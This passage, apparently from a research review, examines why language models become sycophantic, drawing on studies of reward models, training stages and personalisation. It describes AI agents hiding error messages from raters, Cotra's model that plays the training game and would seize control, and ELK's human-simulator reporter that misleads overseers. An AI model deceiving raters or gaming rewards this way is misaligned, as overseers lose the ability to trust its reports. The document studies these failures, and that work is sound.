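The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. Its average overestimation minus its average underestimation must therefore be larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

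Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. In one example, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the rater doesn't suspect that a log without error messages hides a failure, training favours the command. In another, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater suspects that the agent skipped the job, training favours a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes success, the trained agent skips the installation. Lang and colleagues tested four such settings with a simulated rater, and standard training never found the truly best policy.

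One objection is that the rater may be able to correct for what is missing. Lang and colleagues agree that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic. A more practical objection is that developers can have a program check the answer, so the reward needn't depend on anyone's belief. In the toy model, this raises w. Programs can check arithmetic and much code, but not most personal advice. Cotra expects developers to combine automated rewards with human judgement, and her argument concerns the part that humans judge.

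The theorem supports this premise without relying on the next one, because the policy in it may have no model of the rater at all. The rater's beliefs shape the reward, and an ideal optimiser finds whatever looks best to the rater, by trial and error if necessary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a policy with a better model of its rater will behave worse. It also concerns hidden facts about what the policy did, whereas factual sycophancy usually concerns an opinion the rater or user already holds.

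A model of the rater can also improve training if the reward-learning system has it. When Lang and colleagues gave that system the simulated rater's beliefs after each log, training found the best policy in three of the four settings. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting were still consistent with more than one account of what the rater valued. Lang and Forré apply the same idea to the robot hand. If the learning system is told that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can credit grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it. Knowing what real people believe is difficult. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but the proof covers only cases where the ratings would determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly.

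### The policy can tell what raters believe

In Cotra's essay, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and bases its rewards largely on human judgement. She argues that Alex would come to understand its own training in detail, including the psychology of the people who reward it. Alex could learn from the ratings what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. It also reads widely about people and machine learning, and the company wants it to understand its situation because that makes it a better assistant. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the way the professor marks essays.

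She expects Alex to use this understanding to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to raters even when it knows they intended something else. If raters are wrong about a fact and Alex knows better, it gets less reward for honesty than for repeating the error. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward by hiding what it had discovered about the solar system.

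Most of the essay concerns whether such a model would eventually seize control from humans. The argument that it would depends on further assumptions, such as that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can and take only basic precautions. The part about raters depends on far fewer assumptions. Cotra writes that telling raters white lies and bending answers to suit their politics wouldn't necessarily be an existential threat.

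However, a policy usually has very little information about the person who will rate its response, who may be a contractor rather than the user, as with InstructGPT. The policy doesn't need to identify the rater, though, if most raters make the same mistake. If 90% of them share a misconception about a drug, p is 0.9 for a rater the policy has no other information about.

This reply supports a somewhat different conclusion. A policy that has learned its raters' common misconceptions will repeat them to every user, including users who know better. It can become sycophantic towards a particular user only if it has learned that the user's opinion predicts the score. Whether the user's opinion predicts the score depends on who the raters are.

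### Training finds this knowledge and strengthens its use

When Cotra calls a behaviour "incentivised", she says she means only that it would earn more reward, not that training will find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known treatment of whether training finds such behaviour.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. To forecast well, it has to work out what will really happen, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to use what the predictor has worked out to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple scenes where people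 are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In simple scenes the person is right, so the two reporters agree. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

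The human simulator is an extreme case of a policy with an excellent model of its rater. It has no wish to please, and it can go wrong even when nobody states an opinion. If the training answers contain even a few systematic mistakes, it outscores the direct translator because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with such mistakes, for example by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They are more concerned that the human simulator scores just as well as the direct translator when the training answers contain no mistakes.

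More informative training data might separate the two. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get those questions wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick humans know, would pass this training and fail only on tricks no human understands.

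Some researchers object that honesty may be simpler, so training would find it first. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues reply that the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but translation can become harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room might take a complicated translation. They are more hopeful about penalising reporters that take a long time to answer, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. Cotra is blunter about relying on simplicity. She thinks it is dangerous to assume that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would still settle on honesty when dishonesty reliably gets more reward.

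Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. Such a failure shows that nothing in the training guarantees honesty, but not how likely training is to produce the human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

Pre-training on human text has also already taught language models a great deal about what people believe and say, so a human simulator would not have to build its model of people from nothing. Sycophancy may not even need a human simulator. A rule such as "favour the answer the user mentioned" is simpler than either reporter, and Chen and colleagues found opinion heads that work roughly like this.

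Training can only reward behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, but base models already shift towards suggested answers, so this limit does little to prevent sycophancy. The opinion heads have a stronger effect in the released Llama model than in its base model. This fits the premise that training strengthens the use of knowledge about the rater, though ratings may not be the cause. The comparison also only tests how models respond to a stated opinion, and reading one requires far less than understanding a rater's psychology.

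### A rival account: sycophancy from a bad model of the rater

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead traces sycophancy to an oversimplified view of what raters like. In the paper's model, this view can keep a policy sycophantic even when honesty would get more reward.

The policy either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them. Raters approve of an agreeing reply with probability p_S and an honest one with probability p_H. The policy isn't given these probabilities, and its model of the rater assumes that they sum to 1. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty is assumed to win it with probability 1 − θ. The model therefore cannot represent a rater who likes both replies or one who dislikes both.

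The policy picks the θ that best fits the ratings it has received. If it agrees in a fraction π of its replies, the best fit is

θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

It then agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and is honest if θ* is below 0.5. This choice determines the ratings it receives next.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeing replies and 80% of honest ones. A policy based on both rates would be honest. But if the policy starts by always agreeing, it gets 60% approval, so θ* is set to 0.6 and the predicted approval for honest replies is only 40%. The policy keeps agreeing and never collects the ratings of honest replies that would correct this prediction. If it starts by always being honest, θ* is 0.2 and it stays honest. Xu and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether each of the two approval rates is above or below 50%.

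| Approval rates | Policy with a correct model | Policy with the single-scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 50%, honest below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Honest above 50%, agreeing below | Is honest | Is honest |
| Both above 50% | Chooses whichever wins more approval | Can settle on either, depending on how it starts |
| Both below 50% | Chooses whichever wins more approval | Can switch back and forth |

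The two accounts are compatible. In both, the policy chooses the reply that it predicts will win more approval. They differ on whether its predictions are accurate, and correcting them can reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on which reply raters actually prefer. In the example above, a better model of the rater removes the sycophancy. If the approval rates are reversed, so that agreeing wins 80% and honesty 60%, a single-scale policy that starts out honest stays honest, because θ* is 0.4, but a policy with a correct model would always agree.

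The trap also depends on how raters give feedback. It can arise only when they rate one reply at a time, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and approve of most replies or very few. If a rater instead sees the honest and the agreeing reply side by side and has to choose one, the two approval rates add up to 100%, so the single-scale model is exactly right and the trap disappears. The same is true of the toy model above, where the expected rewards for the true and the false answer always add up to 1.

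Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model repeatedly chose between an agreeing and an honest reply and saw whether its choice had earned a reward. The prompt included its ten most recent results. The researchers varied the two reward rates over a grid, with 50 rounds at each point. The models were reliably honest only when honest replies earned a reward more than half of the time and agreeing replies less than half. When both rates were high, some runs settled on agreeing and others on honesty, and when both were low, the models switched often between the two.

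The results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler habit of repeating choices that were usually rewarded and dropping those that usually weren't. The researchers also didn't change the models' weights, so the experiment shows how models respond to rewards listed in a prompt, not what training on ratings does to them.

There is separate evidence that models misjudge what people want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the people behind requests for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. Yet in a user study, people asking the same question expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned their assumptions from conversations between humans. They also changed how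 socially sycophantic a model was by altering its internal representation of these assumptions, which indicates that the assumptions affect behaviour.

This supports the idea that a wrong model of a person can cause sycophancy, but not that the cause is the specific mistake Xu and colleagues propose. When asked to score one forum writer from 0 to 1, Llama-70B gave 0.6 for seeking validation and 0.8 for seeking objectivity. Its stated scores, at least, didn't put wanting agreement and wanting honesty at opposite ends of one scale.

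## What ratings reward, and what training on them adds

The argument holds only if ratings favour agreement and training on them makes models agree more. Researchers have measured both. There is fairly strong evidence that ratings favour agreement at least sometimes, but two studies from late 2026 found that models were already sycophantic before their developers trained them on any ratings.

### What raters and reward models choose

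Much of the evidence on ratings goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Anthropic researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from one of the company's preference datasets. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworker's choice from these labels. It was correct on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

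Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, so when a response agrees with the user but is false, its falsehood counts against it even though its agreement helps.

The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of reply: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

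The sycophantic reply beat the brief correction on 95% of misconceptions, perhaps partly because the brief correction gave no explanation. The explained correction usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions (those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true) the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so they had no personal reason to want it confirmed, and their errors look more like ignorance than a preference for flattery.

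Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. With responses from an earlier Claude model, increasing N up to 32 reduced factual sycophancy and "mimicry", in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and so did biased feedback, meaning kinder comments on a text that the user says they like. Both were already present when reinforcement learning began.

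The researchers also rescored the responses with the same reward model after adding to the start of each conversation a short dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selecting responses with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic results. The reward model therefore contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect, so some of the reward for agreement came from a fault in its scoring and not simply from missing information.

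### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a fixed reward increases agreement. (This is a different team from the one that compared how users and credible sources sway newer models.) They consider a user who states a false belief and sort the possible responses into those that agree (A = 1) and those that don't (A = 0). Let k be the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the drift penalty β in the toy model. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response y by e^(k·r(y)), where r(y) is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It follows that

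change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own responses, and Z is the average of e^(k·r) over them. Agreement rises if agreeing responses are over-represented among the responses that score highly. Because A has only two values, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) over agreeing and other responses. When optimisation is weak, this is close to

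change ≈ k · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing).

The last factor is the mean reward gap, and its sign determines whether weak optimisation makes the model more or less sycophantic. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and almost zero when it nearly always gives the same one.

Take the user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and suppose that the reply "5" always scores one point more than the reply "6". Training then has these effects:

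| Rate of "5" before training | After weak optimisation (k = 1) | After strong optimisation (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model that is confident in its own knowledge is almost immune. The middle column supports this, but the last column shows that enough optimisation can overcome a good deal of confidence, unless the starting model never says "5".

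Under stronger optimisation, rare responses with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% are brilliant and score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.25. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, optimisation at k = 0.2 raises agreement to 53%, but at k = 1 the brilliant corrections outweigh the difference in averages and agreement falls to 25%. If the scores were reversed, a few very persuasive sycophantic responses would raise agreement instead. This is one possible reason the Claude 2 reward model reduced mimicry in one experiment while mimicry rose in the other, although the starting models and prompts also differed.

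### Where the reward gap comes from

With unlimited ratings that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model learns to score agreement slightly lower on average.

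Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and prefer the reply that matches it. If the second reason matters much, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. The paper does not test this conjecture.

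The best-known case in which users rated replies to their own prompts is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew. OpenAI published two posts about it. The first, as Shapira and colleagues summarise it, blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals. This is consistent with the second post, which described an added reward for thumbs-up clicks. In the theorem's terms, OpenAI had changed r, and the change probably made the reward gap more positive on prompts where users wanted encouragement.

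The episode fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it. The update combined several changes, so the effect of the clicks is hard to isolate. Clicks also differ from paid comparisons in more than who makes them, since a user sees only one reply and has no reason to look for its flaws. The episode does show that a single training update can make a frontier model noticeably more sycophantic.

### How often the gap favours agreement

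Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards that three open reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to supportive and accurate responses. The prompts were factual questions to which the user had added a guess or a challenge. For each one, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a guess.

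So on most prompts these reward models favoured correction. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the two sets of instructions produce different styles, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whether or not the reply agrees with the user. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and guesses blue.

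The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As the theorem predicts, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so the result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's responses to another's. It provides little evidence about whether human raters caused the gap. In a separate comparison, a released model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it came from.

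The theorem doesn't require the policy to have any information about raters, but it treats each prompt separately, as if the policy could learn exactly which prompts reward agreement. Suppose that agreeing scores one point more on 35% of prompts and one point less on the rest, that the starting model agrees 10% of the time on every prompt, and that k is 5. A policy that can distinguish the two groups ends up agreeing on about 33% of prompts, while one that can't must use a single rate for all prompts, and the best such rate is about 2%.

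In this example, better prediction of the reward makes the policy much more sycophantic, although the ratings are the same. The effect could reverse if agreement earned a higher reward than correction on most prompts. Under very strong optimisation, the policy that can't tell prompts apart would then agree everywhere, while the one that predicts reward better would still correct users on the prompts where correction earned more.

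### Deference before any rating

The theorem describes how optimisation changes a starting model, but not how sycophantic that model already is. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in 13 model versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and 40 sentences that name one of the options.

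A small example shows why it helps to measure firmness and push separately. Suppose a base model's answer leads the suggested one by 2 in log odds. A suggestion with a push of 3 would flip the answer. If the released version starts with a lead of 8, the same push leaves a lead of 5, and the answer stays the same.

This happens in practice. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few percentage points. A firmer model also keeps its wrong answers when a user offers the right one.

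Any mention of an option makes a model more likely to choose it, so a large part of an opinion's effect on the model's answer isn't deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer is B. Studies that compare a prompt containing an opinion with a prompt containing none therefore count some priming as sycophancy.

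Beyond this priming, base models already rank sources. Yao and colleagues tested whether post-training changes the ranking. They picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or a source who "said" something against one who "insisted" it, and ran each one in every lineage and on every question set. The direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

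Post-training changed the size of the differences. In base models, a professor's statement or a first-person opinion had a push about 1 greater than a bare mention did. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models the difference was between 2 and 4, but in the Llama family it stayed roughly the same. Base models gave an unreliable stranger's statement about as much weight as a bare mention, and post-trained models gave it slightly less.

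One of the ten comparisons bears directly on pleasing the user. "I insist the answer is B" generally swayed models more than a professor's statement did, even in base models. In base models, this difference can hardly be a policy's response to a person who will rate it, because a base model has no user. It continues text, and in human writing the answer that follows a first-person claim like this often agrees with it. When the researchers added "User" and "Assistant" labels for the OLMo-2 base model, the first-person claim no longer swayed it more than the professor's statement did.

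### Capitulation arrives with the conversation format

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected after the model had answered. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models kept most of their answers and almost all of their firmest fifth. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The researchers left out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

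Most of this capitulation appeared before any preference training. In Tülu 3, the supervised fine-tuned version capitulated most, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, however, the capitulation rate rose at every stage from supervised fine-tuning to release.

Objections that named another answer changed the models' answers more often. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", every OLMo-2 version trained beyond the base model switched to B on all of its firmest answers, and the released Llama and Mistral models did so on nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because they would expect a model that treated the objection as evidence to switch less often when it was more certain. The released Qwen2.5 model, however, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

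The claim that post-training creates capitulation holds much better when the user only expresses doubt than when the user names a rival answer. The Llama base model mostly ignored the bare objection, but it changed its answer on about half of the questions when the user named an alternative, however firm its first answer had been. These measurements cover only single-letter answers after at most two turns, so they may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

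### Three pipelines, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour in three smaller sets of models whose developers have published each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after a rebuttal, sided with the opinion in an invented biography (50% would be neutral), and showed social sycophancy on the ELEPHANT benchmark. The table gives the rates in per cent.

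| Measure | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
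| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

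The 92% includes whatever the base model already had, so it understates the importance of the later stages. In Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 21.4 points between the base and final models. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 12.7 of these points and preference training for 7.2, about a third. In OLMo 3, the later stages raised all three measures. For social sycophancy, though, supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the rise in every model.

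The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last stage. Yang and colleagues describe that stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a program checks the answers, agreeing with a user's politics should not increase the reward. The rise may be a side effect of training on something else, so an increase in sycophancy isn't necessarily a response to approval.

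Averages also hide some large effects of preference training. The social score combines four measures and leaves out others. When a forum had judged a writer to be in the wrong, preference training made OLMo 3 validate the writer's feelings more often (88% of the time, up from 74%) and give indirect advice more often (84%, up from 66%). It also made the model accept the writer's framing of events less often (71%, down from 88%). The social score includes only the first of these changes, and the score rose by 4 points.

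Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They used pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with the user to find a direction inside each model, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for supervised fine-tuning.

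This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. One typical example from a top-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about a Mr Johnson taking his children to the pool, and another is a summary of a friendly email. Neither is sycophantic, so the direction seems to pick up a pleasant tone or the presence of named people as well as sycophancy. In all three families, the responses that raters chose activated the direction more strongly than the ones they rejected. Preference training directly compares chosen and rejected responses, so it can push a model towards agreement even with far fewer examples.

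### How far the studies agree

Base models gave way far more often under Yang and colleagues' rebuttals than under Yao and colleagues' bare objection, probably only partly because the rebuttals escalate in pressure. Every rebuttal also names a specific wrong answer. Half of them come before the question, so they test deference to a suggestion rather than capitulation. When the rebuttal comes after the answer, the transcript given to the base model ends with "Revised Answer:", which invites a change.

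The two studies got similar results when they used comparable objections. In Yao and colleagues' test, the Llama base model flipped on about half of the questions when the user named an alternative. In the other study, the same model dropped 59% of its correct answers. Both studies also found that preference training reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 and that the later training stages increased it in the OLMo family, although they tested different generations of OLMo. The effect of preference training seems to depend on the training recipe. Yao and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which capitulation grew mainly at the preference stage.

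None of this contradicts the theorem, which is only that agreement rises where the reward favours it. If the reward gap favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, different training recipes should move sycophancy in different directions. In practice, the theorem's starting model has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the studies of training stages help to show what p is before optimisation changes it. A direct test would measure the reward gap in each recipe's preference data and check whether it predicts which measures of sycophancy rise.

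The findings conflict with the stronger claim that sycophancy comes from ratings. The Anthropic researchers noted in 2023 that models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggested that earlier stages of training contributed. Base models defer to suggestions and show much of the opinion agreement. Emotional validation, and backing down when a user expresses doubt without giving a reason, appear largely with supervised fine-tuning.

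### What small open models can and cannot show

Experiments on small open models can show that a model doesn't need ratings to become sycophantic, but they are much less informative about how much ratings add to a frontier model. The three pipelines that Yang and colleagues studied use DPO or a variant of it, which trains on a fixed set of paired responses. A company that runs reinforcement learning against a reward model lets the policy generate new responses and find whatever scores well, and the company may also optimise harder. The table for "5" and "6" shows that the strength of optimisation can matter more than where the model started.

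Model size is less of a concern for deference to suggestions, because Yao and colleagues found effects at least as large in open models of up to 72 billion parameters. But no one outside the large companies can run the same comparison on the training stages of GPT-4o or Claude, so the evidence for those models comes from their developers' reports. The two clearest reports, on Claude 2 and the GPT-4o update, both describe some forms of sycophancy increasing with training on ratings.

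Ratings may also have influenced the open models indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, frontier models wrote a sizeable part of the supervised fine-tuning data, and those models had already gone through preference training. If a frontier model learned to validate users because its raters liked it, a small model that imitates its replies can learn the same habit without receiving any ratings. The stage at which a behaviour appears in the small model is then weak evidence of where it first came from. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored one dataset of human preferences and found that it activated their sycophancy direction less than the training data did, but they did not examine the frontier models' own training.

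### What an early origin means for pleasing raters

A sycophantic reply is poor evidence that a policy has learned to please its raters. A base model can give the same reply because it is the likeliest continuation of the text, and a fine-tuned model can give it by imitating agreeable demonstrations. Unlike a policy that has learned what scores well, neither has been rewarded in training for predicting a rater. The fine-tuned model may even reproduce what pleased another model's raters, and keep doing so when its own raters would prefer a correction.

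Even when sycophancy starts elsewhere, training on ratings can fail to remove it. The Anthropic researchers argued that reinforcement learning should have trained sycophancy out if the Claude 2 reward model had strongly penalised it, but sycophancy remained. They also instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the selection used an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

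## Knowing more about the user, and guessing wrong

A chatbot can learn a lot about its user from earlier conversations, a stored profile or a remark about their week. If better models of people make AI models more sycophantic, sycophancy should rise as the chatbot's model of the user becomes more accurate. Most experiments on personalisation can't test this because they compare a model that has information about the user with one that has none, without checking what the model infers from that information. In their study of real conversations, Jain and colleagues checked this by asking the users.

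### Two weeks of real conversations

Thirty-eight students from 11 US colleges sent a study chatbot any text query they would normally put to an AI model. GPT 4.1 Mini answered each person in one continuous conversation. Over two weeks, the average participant sent 90 queries, which produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation. People asked about statistics, emails, household chores and anime, and only a few topics were political. Seventeen participants called themselves liberal or very liberal, ten moderate, and eleven conservative or very conservative.

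To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration, abortion and taxes. For each topic, a participant read two explanations from the same model, one written with the participant's conversation as context and one written without any context. The participant rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the explanations for half of the topics and GPT 4.1 Mini for the other half.

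Both models also guessed each participant's politics from the conversation. Participants scored these guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Forty-five percent of participants rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini's.

### Mirroring rose with accuracy

Having the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings by itself. What mattered was how well the model had guessed. The researchers fitted a regression in which

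change in rating = b₁ + b₂ × accuracy of the guess + terms for gender and politics.

The estimate of b₂ was 0.20 for Claude (p = 0.009) and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini (p = 0.033). With Claude, having the conversation raised ratings by 0.41 points more for a participant whose politics the model described very accurately (accuracy 2) than for one whose politics it didn't infer (accuracy 0). With GPT 4.1 Mini, the difference was 0.25 points.

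These figures compare two kinds of participant. The rise over an explanation written without the conversation is smaller. Averaged over the participants' gender and politics, the same regressions imply a rise of about 0.3 points for Claude and 0.1 for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model's guess was very accurate. When the model had inferred nothing, the conversation seems to have made the explanations slightly less like the participant's views.

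This is the most direct evidence linking a more accurate model of a person to more sycophancy towards them, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not control how accurate the guesses were, so something else could explain both. For example, someone who discusses politics makes their views easier to guess and also gives the model more political text to imitate. Accuracy varies only between people, so the sample for this question is 38 people, however many explanations they rated. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the 95% confidence interval for b₂ runs from about 0.01 to 0.24.

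Generous raters could also produce part of the result. The regression has no term for how people rated the explanations written without their conversation when the guesses about them were accurate, so people who rate everything highly, including the guess, would inflate the apparent effect of accuracy. Jain and colleagues also plotted the change between each person's paired ratings, which cancels out this generosity. The change still tended to be more positive where the guess was better.

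A high accuracy score doesn't always mean the model learned much about the user. In one example from the survey, a participant had talked mainly about statistics, lab results and professional emails. One model inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" that values evidence and transparency, while the other declined to guess. Many people would accept that description of themselves, whatever their politics.

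In a similar comparison for personal advice, participants rated how closely each reply matched what they would tell a friend. Claude's replies matched more closely when it had described the participant's personality more accurately (0.18 points per step of accuracy, about the same as for politics). There was no such relationship for GPT 4.1 Mini.

It is unclear whether any of this counts as sycophancy. The survey's two sample explanations on election integrity proposed different policies, voter identification and paper ballots. Neither explanation is false, and the prompt asked for only one policy, so a model that picks the one a reader would like is tailoring a choice that has no right answer. It would be more clearly sycophantic if it also left out objections it would mention to someone else, but a similarity rating can't show that. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more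 agreeable*, Jain argues that models can personalise in many ways without becoming overly agreeable, and calls separating personalisation from agreeableness an important task for future work.

### Memory profiles, and text about nobody

The results for social sycophancy look quite different. The researchers took ten posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had judged against the writer in all ten. They had ChatGPT rewrite the posts as situations any student might describe. Five models replied, and GPT-4o counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

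The models answered with no context and with three kinds of context. The first was a participant's conversation. The second was a memory profile, a summary of the participant's personality in at most 20 sentences, which a model had extracted from that conversation. The third was a set of machine-written conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the user. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

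| Model | Rate with no context | Unrelated text | User's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |

Strictly speaking, the last two columns apply only to participants who were neither men nor liberal, but the researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics.

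In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, a person's own conversation increased sycophancy about as much as text that said nothing about them, so knowledge of the user can't explain the increase. Jain suggests in MIT's article that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's figures are the least reliable because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated texts and 38% of the participants' conversations.

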